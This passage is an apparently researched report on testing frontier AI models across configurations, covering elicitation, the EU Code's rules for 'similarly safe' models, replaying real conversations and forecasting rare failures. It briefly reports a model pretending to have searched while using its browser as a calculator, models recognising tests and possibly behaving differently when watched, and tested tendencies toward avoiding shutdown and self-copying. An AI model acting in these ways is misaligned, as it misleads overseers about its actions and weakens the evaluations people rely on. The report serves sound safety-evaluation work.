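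Selecting the strongest setup works only if evaluators can identify it. Starace found no scaffold that suited every model, so evaluators need to try several. OpenAI leaves open how outside evaluators should test propensity. In those tests, pushing the model as hard as possible may change the tendency under study.

### Attackers and expected use in the EU Code

Independent experts drafted the EU Code, and companies may use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signing is voluntary, and the signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Safety and Security chapter covers only the most advanced models.

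Appendix 3.2 of that chapter sets two minimum conditions for elicitation. Developers must match what the relevant misuse actors could do to bring out the model's abilities. They must also match the expected use context, for instance with equivalent scaffolds and tools. That context includes products the developer is planning or considering, as well as known products built on similar models, unless the developer can rule out a similar use of its own model.

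If rival coding agents already run overnight with internet access, Heron's developer could not justify testing only ten-minute sessions by saying that it has no such product yet. The misuse condition is less definite because the appendix does not describe the attackers. The Code's separate rules on protecting model weights describe one kind of attacker as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. A developer could start from that description when planning elicitation, though the Code does not require it to.

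Under the Code's glossary, a developer also cannot test only one version. In risk assessment, "model" generally means all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced versions, those same versions with few or no safeguards, and versions in wide use. Versions may differ in their tools or safeguards as well as their weights, so many of them are configurations in the sense used here. For Heron, this suggests at least three tests: the coding agent with all its tools, the same agent without safeguards, and the chat assistant that most people use.

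Developers' published practices vary. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' reported methods with Appendix 3.2. These methods include flexible token limits in hacking tests and results that allow five attempts in tests on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

Threat scenarios and product plans are still guesses about how Heron will be used. A customer may connect it to a tool nobody at the company considered, and that configuration will be missing from any list based on foreseeable use.

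### Replaying real conversations

Records of how people used an earlier model reduce the need to guess which configurations to test. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI use a method they call deployment simulation. They take conversations that users had with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. A language model with fixed instructions then counts how often each known kind occurs, and the count serves as a forecast. After release, the team repeats the count on real traffic to check the forecast.

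The team applied this to about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, it recorded its forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates. Forecast and real rates correlated strongly across releases (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). Where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 comparable cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts.

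On average, the simulation did no better than a much simpler forecast, which assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as its predecessor. The simpler forecast was better for 9 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior. But the simulation did better on 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation is most useful when a new model behaves differently from the old one, which is when a developer most needs a warning.

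The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Differences between the simulated and real environments caused most of the large errors. Williams and colleagues estimate that without these differences, no forecast would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5.

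Tools make the environment particularly hard to reproduce. OpenAI cannot let an unreleased model run commands on live systems, because the test might cause the harm it was meant to predict. The files and services that the old model used may also have changed. The team therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses. For each of about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, the team gave this simulator the original session, the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services.

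A judge then compared real and simulated sessions side by side. It mistook the simulated session for the real one in 49.5% of cases, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulator had none of these aids, the rate was 11.6%. Both the simulator and the judge were based on GPT-5.4, so a different judge might identify more of the simulated sessions.

The main study left out OpenAI's API, its coding agent, enterprise customers and conversations with attached files. A similar study of Heron would cover little beyond the chat assistant, and it would have no examples from products that did not yet exist. The main study's team also warns that their results do not show robustness to sudden changes in what a model can do or access.

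Outsiders can use a less accurate version of the method. When the team replaced OpenAI's records with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44.

### What a clean sample proves

The bound used earlier for the chat assistant, 3 divided by the number of clean runs, is called the rule of three. If the true rate is *p*, the probability that *n* independent runs are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, or about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper bound at 95% confidence is about 3/*n*.

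If a million test conversations contain no failures, the true failure rate could still be 3 per million. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A sample of one million has only about a 10% chance of containing one, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would produce about ten such failures daily.

The bound holds only for the distribution that the runs came from. Suppose the developer gets 100 clean runs in each of the 16 configurations above. The 1,600 runs give a bound of 0.19%, but it applies only when the configuration for each run is picked at random from those 16. Each of the 16 on its own has a bound of 3%. A bound that holds for all 16 at once is higher, about 5.8%, because 16 separate bounds have more chances to be wrong. The other 416 configurations have no bound.

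The runs also have to be independent. If 2,000 runs consist of 20 prompts repeated 100 times each, and the prompt largely determines the outcome, the evidence is closer to 20 observations than to 2,000. An attacker who keeps adjusting requests until one succeeds is also not sampling from the distribution that was tested.

Testing a random sample of configurations supports a claim about the whole range, but a weaker one than a worst-case claim, which allows no configuration to exceed the permitted level. If the developer draws 60 of the 432 configurations at random, tests each thoroughly and finds none above that level, it can be 95% confident that at most about 5% of the range, or about 20 configurations, exceeds it.

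### Forecasting behaviour too rare to observe

A sample with no failures can still show how close the model came to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure each request's "elicitation probability", the probability that it produces a bad reply, instead of recording whether it did so once. If the model refuses a request 9,999 times in 10,000, the elicitation probability is 0.01%, and a single attempt would almost certainly miss the bad reply.

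The highest elicitation probability in a set of requests tends to rise in a regular way as the set grows. Jones and colleagues convert each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*). Among the highest scores, the score that one request in *n* reaches rises linearly with log *n*. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger numbers of requests.

In an invented example, evaluators have tested 1,000 requests, and −log₁₀ *p* falls by a third, from 6 for the 1-in-100 request to 4 for the 1-in-1,000 request. The straight line implies that −log₁₀ *p* falls by another third of its current value with each further tenfold increase in rarity.

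| How rare the request is | Elicitation probability | |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0001% | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1 in 1 million | 6.5% | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude models from 2024, using requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 test requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Forecasting too low a third of the time is a serious weakness in a worst-case claim, but the forecast still gives more warning than merely reporting that the test found no failures.

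Another experiment in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* varied the configuration. The team generated 100,000 system prompts that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs and personalities, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. They used a small sample of prompts to forecast the highest probability of a bad answer that any prompt in a much larger set would produce. The forecasts were off by 5 percentage points on average, and by 14 when no prompt in the sample had made the bad answer the more likely one. Because the questions were multiple-choice, the results may not apply to agents.

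The method assumes that later requests resemble the tested ones, and the experiments covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of requests. It does not account for attackers who adapt to the model. The team could read the probability of a fixed phrase directly from the model, but for open-ended replies it had to sample each request at least 100 times. Repeating an agent's hour-long coding task that often would use up most test budgets.

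### Strange tests and strange uses

Critics often object that propensity evaluations use unrealistic settings. Some tests give a model a goal, tell it that it is about to be deleted, and urge it to consider what this means for the goal. One honesty test casts the model as a secret service agent being questioned by the President. Models can often recognise such scenarios as tests. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify its own transcripts, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of those from each traditional evaluation and 5.4% of those from real conversations. In tests for scheming, its written reasoning showed awareness that it was being evaluated in 26.8% of runs, compared with 0.018% in real traffic.

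A model that suspects it is being tested might behave better than usual. It might also show less restraint because nothing seems to be at stake, so bad results can be as hard to interpret as good ones.

But real use also includes strange or badly built configurations, which evaluators would leave untested if they made every scenario calm, plausible and well built. Programmers run coding agents in loops that send the same prompt repeatedly, often overnight and unsupervised, until every check passes. Some system prompts contain warnings in capital letters not to waste tokens. A software fault can trap an agent in repetitive reasoning while it still has access to a command line. An agent without a search tool or today's date may treat a true report of recent events as fiction.

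This is a good argument for testing models under pressure, with poor supervision and with faulty tools, because customers create those conditions. It does not justify every contrived scenario. Evaluators can often check records of real use to see whether each odd feature of a scenario occurs in practice. The Code's glossary similarly gives documenting how a test environment differs from the real world as one way to show that results carry over. Unfortunately, many of the strangest configurations run through programming interfaces and coding agents, which OpenAI's main simulation study left out.

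Realism matters most when a test measures how often a model fails, because a 20% failure rate in a scenario that one customer in a million creates has little bearing on the average customer. It matters less in a capability test, where one success is enough to show that the model can do the task, even in an absurd scenario.

### An order of work for a limited budget

Suppose Heron's developer can afford 1,000 agent runs and many single replies, which cost far less. It could proceed as follows.

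1. **Set the range and the level before testing.** List the configurations on sale, those that customers can create, and those that a capable attacker could build. Exclude a configuration only if a technical limit, such as a token cap, keeps people from using it.
2. **Spend 250 runs on the strongest credible elicitation.** Remove the safeguards, try two or three scaffolds, and raise the budget until the scores level off or the money runs out. If Heron turns out to have the dangerous ability, stop looking for it and move the remaining runs to safeguards and behaviour.
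3. **Replay real conversations through the products as sold.** This costs few agent runs and finds the common failures. Include coding sessions if the developer can simulate their tools.
4. **Run the 16 pairwise configurations 20 times each.** A failure that occurs in 5% of a configuration's runs has a 64% chance of appearing at least once in 20, so a clean result here is only a first screen.
5. **Spend 80 runs on combinations of three or more settings that a known mechanism makes suspicious.** Long runs with summaries and a rule in the user's message belong here, as do unattended loops with a broken tool.
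6. **Spend 200 runs around the worst configuration so far.** Repeat it to check that the result was not luck, then change one setting at a time. Each of Heron's configurations has 12 neighbours that differ from it in a single setting.
7. **Use the last 150 runs on configurations drawn at random from the whole range, one run each.** If all of them are clean, the average failure rate across the range is below about 2% at 95% confidence. If one of them reveals a failure that the deliberate search missed, the developer needs a wider safety margin or a better search.

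How to divide the runs depends on the threat. If the main worry is that people will misuse Heron's hacking skills, more runs should go to the strongest elicitation. If the main worry is that the coding agent will accidentally damage a customer's systems, the developer should move runs from the second step to pairwise testing and suspicious combinations. Those tests should use the products' own scaffolds and last as long as customers' runs do.

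## What rules and developers accept in place of direct testing

Suppose Heron's developer carries out this plan, releases the model, and four months later wants to sell Heron Mini, a smaller and cheaper model that it trained to imitate Heron's answers. Repeating every test would be expensive, so the developer would rather run a few cheap ones, argue that Heron Mini is no more dangerous than Heron, and use Heron's results in place of the remaining tests.

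The EU Code, which the European Commission published on July 10, 2025, has detailed rules on when a developer may argue this way. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, enforcement of the underlying duties in the AI Act began on August 2, 2026, but developers have until August 2, 2027 to comply for models they released before August 2, 2025.

### Which models can serve as a reference

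The developer first needs a safe reference model. Under Appendix 2 of the European Commission's Safety and Security Chapter, a model qualifies as one only for a particular systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk from the abilities of the most advanced models. Developers must consider at least four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. Heron might be a safe reference for biological weapons but not for cyberattacks.

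A model can qualify in two ways. The first is for its developer to put it through the Code's full risk assessment, judge the risks acceptable, and send a Model Report (a detailed account of the model, its tests and its safeguards) to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The second is for the model to have been on the market before the Commission published the chapter. The second way requires no assessment under the Code, so a developer can avoid some duties for a new model by comparing it with one that nobody has assessed by the Code's standards.

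Two further conditions apply in both cases. One is that the developer must have sufficient visibility into the reference model's design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes that developers have this visibility into their own models, and into any other model if they have everything needed to assess it fully, including the weights. A rival's model available only through an API would therefore make a poor reference. An open-weight model is a better candidate, but the developer may still know too little about its training.

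A reference model also qualifies only if there are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. This condition matters most for the older models. If researchers showed in 2026 that a model from early 2025 could break into company networks with a better scaffold, that model would no longer qualify on its release date alone.

The older models are also of little use to companies at the frontier. In a statement reprinted with Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models then on the EU market. A flagship model from late 2026 would almost certainly outscore all three, so it could not qualify as similarly safe.

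Developers with less advanced models may benefit more. The AI Act presumes systemic risk in any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, but they also cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass that threshold within a few years.

### Three conditions for the new model

Heron Mini counts as a "similarly safe or safer model" for a given risk if it meets three conditions. The first is that the developer, after its usual search for risks, does not reasonably foresee any materially different risk scenario for Heron Mini than for Heron. For example, if Heron Mini were small enough to run on a laptop and the developer published its weights, people could use it without the developer's classifiers. The scenarios for Heron would not cover that, because Heron stays on the developer's servers.

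The second condition is that Heron Mini must score lower than Heron, or equal to it within a negligible margin of error, on every relevant light-weight benchmark. The developer may disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase risk. To use this exception, the developer has to judge how capability relates to risk, which the benchmarks alone are not enough to determine.

The benchmarks may be light-weight, but the developer must run them under the Code's general rules for model evaluations. These rules require state-of-the-art methods, and Appendix 3 adds requirements on elicitation. Comparing Heron Mini in a weak scaffold with Heron in a strong one would therefore not meet the Code's requirements.

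Third, there must be no known difference between the models that could reasonably be foreseen to increase the risk materially, and no other reasonable grounds to think the risk has increased. Relevant differences include those in architecture, abilities, tendencies, safeguards and affordances (what a model can reach or use, such as tools and computing power). This condition could catch problems the scores miss. For example, if Heron Mini had learned Heron's skills but refused fewer requests, it could score lower on every capability benchmark and still be more dangerous.

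A developer seems to benefit from not looking, because of the word "known". The Code limits this by requiring open-ended testing of each model for unexpected behaviour, in addition to standard benchmarks. It also requires a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors and missing information about the reference model. But it gives no number for that margin or for a negligible error, and does not name the benchmarks. Models with equal scores may also pose different risks.

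In these comparisons, unlike in the rest of the risk assessment, "model" means a single version, so the developer has to compare one version of Heron Mini with one version of Heron. If Heron Mini's coding agent has internet access that the reference version of Heron lacked, the third condition requires the developer to consider whether this raises the risk.

A model can also lose its status as a safe reference. If researchers found a scaffold that made Heron far better at cyberattacks, the developer would have six months to compare Heron Mini with another safe reference or to complete everything it had skipped. Appendix 2 does not require the developer to withdraw Heron Mini in the meantime. Other parts of the Code might require this, because a developer may proceed with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable.

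### What the developer may skip

A successful comparison removes four duties.

| Duty removed | Extent |
|---|---|
| Evaluation by independent outsiders as part of the full assessment | Only for the risk in question |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards and to the model's written reasoning | Only for the risk in question |
| An updated Model Report every six months, for a developer's most capable models | Only if the model has the status for every identified risk |
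| A published summary of the Model Report | The Code does not say whether the model needs the status for every risk |

If all of a developer's models have the status, it also does not have to publish a summary of its overall safety framework.

The biggest saving probably comes from skipping the outside evaluation. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of adequate time for most risks and methods, so skipping the evaluation could bring a release forward by a month. But outside evaluators may find things that the developer's staff missed, and a developer that relies on the comparison goes without their work both before and after release.

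The developer of Heron Mini must still do the following:

- identify the model's risks and describe how they could lead to harm;
- run its own evaluations, with the required elicitation;
- estimate the risks and decide, with a safety margin, whether they are acceptable;
- put adequate safeguards and security in place;
- send the AI Office a Model Report, explaining how both models meet the conditions of comparison;
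- monitor the model after release, report serious incidents, and update the Model Report if its reasoning no longer holds.

Under the Code, evidence from a similar model therefore mainly replaces outside testing. The developer still has to test the new model itself, because nothing in the chapter exempts similarly safe models from the developer's own evaluations altogether. It may be able to test less thoroughly, since Appendix 2 refers to "exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full assessment, and a general principle of the Code makes the level of scrutiny proportionate to the risk. Developers also need not repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate.

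A separate exemption also depends on comparison with another model. If a model's capabilities are inferior to those of at least one open-weight model, its developer does not have to follow the Code's rules on protecting weights from theft, since a thief could download the better model instead. This exemption doesn't require the open-weight model to be safe.

### Comparing with a model that was itself compared

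Suppose Heron Mini gains the status by comparison with Heron, and a year later the developer wants to use Heron Mini as the reference for Heron Mini 2. Appendix 2 does not clearly allow or forbid this.

A reference model must have completed the full assessment, and the AI Office must have received its Model Report. Heron Mini can meet both requirements, which supports allowing it as a reference model. It had no outside evaluation, but the Code did not require one, so the developer could say that the model completed every step that applied.

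The rule on lost references supports the opposite reading. If Heron loses its status, the developer may have to complete "all previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of Heron Mini's full assessment. That wording implies a model accepted by comparison has not completed the whole assessment. The Code's rules are also meant to be interpreted in light of their purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk, which favours the stricter reading.

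The choice of which earlier model to compare against matters because small differences can add up. Suppose the developer treats 1 percentage point as negligible on a hacking benchmark. Heron scores 40%, and each of five successors scores 1 point more than the model before it. Each successor passes when compared with the previous model, yet the fifth scores 45% and no outsider has evaluated any model since Heron. If the developer had compared every successor with Heron, the second would have failed. The safety margin might end this sequence earlier, but only if the developer applies it to the total change since Heron.

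A chain also slows corrections. If Heron loses its status, the developer has six months to deal with Heron Mini. If Heron Mini loses its status only at the end of that period, Heron Mini 2 might go another six months without the missing tests. Comparing every model with the last one that outsiders evaluated would avoid both problems.

### New tools for unchanged weights

The Code can also require a new assessment when a model's weights have not changed. Under Measure 7.6, a developer must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risks has been materially undermined. Besides further training, the Code's examples include additional tools, more inference compute and new integrations into AI systems, if they materially change the model or its use.

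Suppose Heron's developer raises the coding agent's limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task. In AISI's hacking tests, the same change let the best models complete much longer tasks, so the developer could hardly call it immaterial without testing. If the change undermines the old justification, the developer must complete the full assessment and update the report before customers get the higher limit. It can reuse earlier work that is still appropriate, such as knowledge tests whose results hardly depend on the token limit.

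Some of the other grounds involve no change to the product, such as a serious incident or near miss with the model or a similar one, or a material improvement in evaluation methods. A company that benefits from its model's similarity to another must therefore also consider the other model's incidents. If someone used Heron in a major cyberattack, the developer would have to ask whether the incident undermined its case for Heron Mini.

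A model accepted by comparison with a similar model is exempt only from the regular six-monthly update. A developer that gives Heron Mini a command line must still check whether Measure 7.6 requires a new assessment and whether the model still meets the conditions for comparison.

The Model Report must also state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. A careful developer could use this requirement to set its own triggers for a new assessment. For example, it could state that its conclusion about Heron assumes no more than 2.5 million tokens per task and no access to other companies' networks. If either condition changed, the developer would need a new assessment, without having to debate what "material" means. The Code also requires developers to set trigger points for lighter tests during a model's life, based for instance on elapsed time,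 training compute, inference compute or user access.

### When developers say they will test again

Developers' own policies also set out when a changed model needs new tests. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a dangerous level of capability, unless an existing report on safeguards already addresses the risks. It covers every new frontier model that OpenAI plans to release and any agent that substantially advances the frontier, even if only staff use it.

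A model already on sale is covered again if a significant change in its deployment means the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. Such changes include letting customers fine-tune the model, releasing its weights, and adding significant new features. Each covered model goes through automated tests, and an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results and decides unclear cases.

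The framework has looser rules for models derived from others. It covers incremental updates and distilled models (smaller models trained on a larger one's outputs) only if their capability increases unexpectedly and significantly. According to a footnote, if OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or quantises (stores with less precise numbers to save memory) a model below the "High" level, the resulting model will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe its capability has increased significantly.

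This relies on evidence from a similar model, which is a sensible starting point because a smaller copy of a weak model is unlikely to be dangerous. But noticing an unexpected increase in capability requires at least some testing of the new model. The footnote also covers fewer important cases than it did in 2025. OpenAI treats Astra as at least High in both biology and hacking, so the footnote would not cover a smaller model distilled from Astra in either field.

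OpenAI's second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, describes how the company meets the EU Code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. When it published the policy on May 28, 2026, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The table compares what the two policies and the Code provide for different changes.

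| Change | EU Code, Measure 7.6 | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training | New assessment if the change undermines the justification | Covered if capability rises unexpectedly and significantly | Named as a possible reason to update the report; lighter tests may follow an updated release |
| New tools, same weights | Named as an example | Covered if a significant new feature makes earlier reports inapplicable | Not named, but covered if integrations materially increase risk |
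| More inference compute | Named as an example | Not named | Not named |
| Serious incident | Named, including incidents with similar models | Not part of the testing scope | Named, without mention of similar models |
| Better evaluation methods | Named as an example | OpenAI reassesses its evaluations "as needed" | Not named |
| Six months pass | Update for the most capable models, with exceptions | No fixed interval | OpenAI decides whether to update |

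OpenAI's governance policy is narrower than the Code in several places. The Code lets a developer skip the six-monthly update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed, while OpenAI requires only that its capabilities have not materially changed. A model that gained new tools but scored the same on capability tests might need an update under the Code but not under OpenAI's policy. The Code also lets a developer skip the update for a similarly safe model, but only if the model has that status for every identified risk. OpenAI's policy omits this condition. The public policy summarizes a longer framework, so the full version may follow the Code more closely.

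OpenAI may also find it hard to show that two models are equally safe on manipulation. The company describes its approach to this risk as exploratory and believes that monitoring after release often addresses it better than testing before release. But the Code's second condition depends on benchmark scores, so a developer without good benchmarks for manipulation has little basis for the comparison.

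California's law requires developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. It leaves large developers to explain in their own frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial. OpenAI's governance policy, which serves as its framework under the law, never uses the phrase "substantially modified". Its closest statement is that OpenAI may run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe that a model's risks have materially changed.

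Earlier policies at other companies set numerical triggers for testing. Version 2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for a comprehensive assessment once effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) had grown at least fourfold in relevant fields, or once six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation improvements had accumulated. Anthropic was still using version 2.2 in November 2025, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), but has since replaced it with version 3. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

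Such numbers are easier to check than words like "material" or "significant". Anthropic also measured the change from the last model that had gone through a comprehensive assessment, so a series of small steps would eventually trigger a new assessment. But a compute trigger measures only training, so a new tool or a larger token budget would not set it off.

OpenAI's triggers may also change soon. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

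### How published reports use related models

Developers were relying on tests of related models before the Code existed. For its o1 report in December 2024, OpenAI ran the standard safety tests on the released version but the dangerous-capability tests on a near-final checkpoint, which outside testers also used. OpenAI argued that the checkpoint's results still applied because later training had made only incremental improvements, such as better instruction-following, and the base model was unchanged. Critics objected that the report's most important results therefore did not describe the released version.

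OpenAI's 2025 study of gpt-oss also used a near-final checkpoint. This was less of a problem because OpenAI was estimating what attackers could turn the model into by modifying its weights, and had changed the checkpoint far more than the last weeks of ordinary training were likely to.

Anthropic's September 2026 report relies on comparisons with Mythos 5.1 and Opus 4.8 to assess the hacking risk of Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share an underlying model, so using Mythos 5.1's capability scores was mostly an inference from one configuration to another. The comparison with Opus 4.8 holds only if Fable 5.1's classifiers work, so Anthropic was right to concentrate its new tests on the classifiers.

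Developers can also report the worst result from several related versions. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) notes that Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.7 describes the evaluations as run on the final released version, but that some of its dangerous-capability scores are the highest among several internal versions, including ones without safeguards. This is a cautious way to decide whether a capability might be present, because a high score from one version is enough to raise concern. It is less useful for comparing models, since the highest score may come from a version that isn't publicly available.

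### Saying which version was tested

Readers can judge such arguments only if the report names the tested version. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Under the standard, developers should specify the exact model version or versions tested, the safeguards active during testing, and any changes to elicitation that those safeguards required. They should also describe the elicitation in sufficient detail and report results under alternative testing conditions.

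STREAM sets requirements for the report, not the quality of the evaluation. A developer that tests a June checkpoint and sells a July one can meet the requirement on versions by disclosing that it did so, even if it has poor reasons for thinking that the June results apply. But disclosure lets readers look for those reasons and ask what changed between the two checkpoints.

When details could help people misuse a model, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers give them to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and publish a statement from that party. The name of the tested version would rarely be that sensitive.

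### Matching a report to the model on sale

Even a report that names the version tested is hard to use if the developer can change the product without telling anyone. Abraham and Bucknall call a change in a deployed system's behaviour a "silent update" unless the developer discloses it and links it to a named version and date. The developer may have changed the weights, a system prompt, a classifier, the available tools or the inference budget.

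One assessment scored nine developers that offer models through an API, using public documents and ordinary API access. Scores averaged 16.4 points, or 44.4% of the maximum, and ranged from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. Most of the developers publish a good deal about safety, but outsiders cannot connect this information to the model they are using.

| What outsiders can find | Developers |
|---|---|
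| Dated or numbered model versions in the API | 9 of 9 |
| Quantitative safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Documentation for selecting a fixed version | 5 of 9 |
| A list showing which fixed version each general model name currently selects | 2 of 9 |
| A safety report that names the fixed, usable version it tested | 1 of 9 |
| A way to verify that the served model is the one in the safety report | 0 of 9 |

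Anthropic was the only developer that named a fixed version, and Abraham and Bucknall consider even this just a partial success. OpenAI's long, detailed report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Customers can select dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", but OpenAI does not say in the report which of them produced the results.

A model can also change while its name stays the same. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months. A customer who tested the first release and kept that name in their software would have switched to later models without testing them. DeepSeek recorded these changes in its release notes, but changelogs generally cover new models better than changes to old ones. Eight of the nine developers publish a changelog, but only two flag safety-relevant changes in it.

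The same weights can also behave differently depending on who hosts them. Microsoft's Azure service, unlike OpenAI's own API, adds content filters to OpenAI models by default. Together AI and Groq both serve gpt-oss-120b, but only Together AI discloses the numerical precision it uses, which can affect the model's behaviour. None of the seven developers with both a chatbot and an API disclose which dated version of a model their chatbot uses, so someone who finds a problem in the chatbot cannot be sure that it also affects API customers.

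Outsiders could try to detect changes by running their own tests, but six of the nine developers have terms of service that either restrict benchmarking or forbid competing uses in language broad enough to discourage testing. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for good-faith tests in the public interest.

The audit measures what developers disclose, not how often they change models silently or whether such changes make models less safe. One person did the scoring, although a second author checked the evidence. A developer may keep complete internal records and share them with regulators. The Code requires signatories to describe their model versions to the AI Office and to include a list of changes whenever they update a Model Report.

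Better public records are technically possible. The hosting company Replicate identifies each deployment by a hash, a short code computed from its contents, so an evaluator can later check that nothing has changed. This would be harder for a service that constantly adjusts its prompts and classifiers, but its developer could still publish a new identifier with each change.

Abraham and Bucknall also propose replacing "material change" with three specific triggers. A large enough shift in capability or refusals, or a new dangerous ability, would require a full re-evaluation. A measurable drift in answers to a fixed set of prompts would require updated documentation. Any change to a component such as the system prompt, a classifier, the tools or the inference budget would have to be disclosed within a fixed period, even if no one had noticed an effect.

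The component trigger would be the most useful for evaluators because it would show when a tested configuration no longer exists, but it could produce so many notices that few people read them. The other two triggers need thresholds, and the numbers in the proposal are only illustrations. A developer could also tune its model to stay stable on the fixed prompts while its behavior changed on others, so the proposal suggests rotating the tests or giving qualified outsiders access to private ones.

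Under the EU Code, outsiders can check particularly little when a developer relies on a comparison with another model. The AI Office would receive the developer's reasons for treating Heron Mini as similarly safe, but the developer would not have to publish a summary of the Model Report or give outside evaluators free access. Customers and independent researchers might therefore never learn which version of Heron was used for the comparison.

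## How to show that two models are similar enough

The developer of Heron Mini has a thorough assessment of Heron and cheap tests of both models. From these it wants to conclude that Heron Mini is no more likely than Heron to help someone carry out a cyberattack. The conclusion needs four premises:

1. Heron's own assessment was adequate and found an acceptable risk.
2. Heron Mini scores no higher than Heron on the cheap tests, which serve as proxies (stand-ins) for the risk itself.
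3. The proxies track the risk in both models, so a lower score means a lower risk.
4. Nothing else that affects the risk differs between the models.

The EU Code's three conditions for a similarly safe model cover much of the same ground.

### Where each premise can fail

A comparison inherits any mistake in the original assessment. If Heron's evaluators missed an ability because their token budget was too small, Heron Mini could match Heron exactly and still be dangerous. The same problem arises in medicine, where *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* warns that showing two experimental therapies are equivalent usually teaches little if neither has good evidence behind it. Confidence in Heron's original assessment rests on the elicitation used in its tests, and should fall as better scaffolds and larger budgets appear.

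Whether Heron Mini scores no higher is a statistical question, and small tests answer it badly, as the calculations below show.

Showing that the proxies track the risk is harder. Suppose Heron correctly answers 80% of written questions about hacking and completes 40% of practice attacks. Heron Mini correctly answers 70% of the questions but completes 45% of the attacks, because its training data included many records of Heron's successful attacks. Scores on the questions would then rank these two models in the wrong order, even though they may have ranked the developer's earlier models correctly.

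*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) cites two findings that make this worry realistic. Jung and colleagues ranked language models by their scores on psychological questionnaires, and the ranking did not match the models' behaviour on corresponding tasks. For sexism and racism, models that ranked higher on the questionnaires tended to rank lower on the tasks. Krakauer found that one underlying factor explained 92% of the variation in four benchmarks among models from 2023 and 2024, but only 64% once models that reason at length arrived. Krakauer calls the analysis preliminary, but it suggests that a relation between scores in one generation of models may not hold in the next.

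The best support for a proxy test comes from running both it and the test it would replace on several models. A single pair of models is not enough. Ten checkpoints of Heron would be weaker evidence than ten independent models, because the checkpoints share most of their training.

The last premise, that nothing else relevant differs, is partly about differences that nobody measured, so supporting it requires knowing how the new model was made. A developer that made the new model by training Heron for two more weeks on similar data can make a good case for this premise, but an outsider who knows only the model's name can't.

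To support a worst-case claim, the two models must also be similar across configurations. If Heron behaves worst with a command line and no classifiers, the developer will naturally test Heron Mini in that configuration. But Heron Mini may behave worst in a different configuration, where Heron behaves well and nobody has tested Heron Mini.

### Results that do not join up

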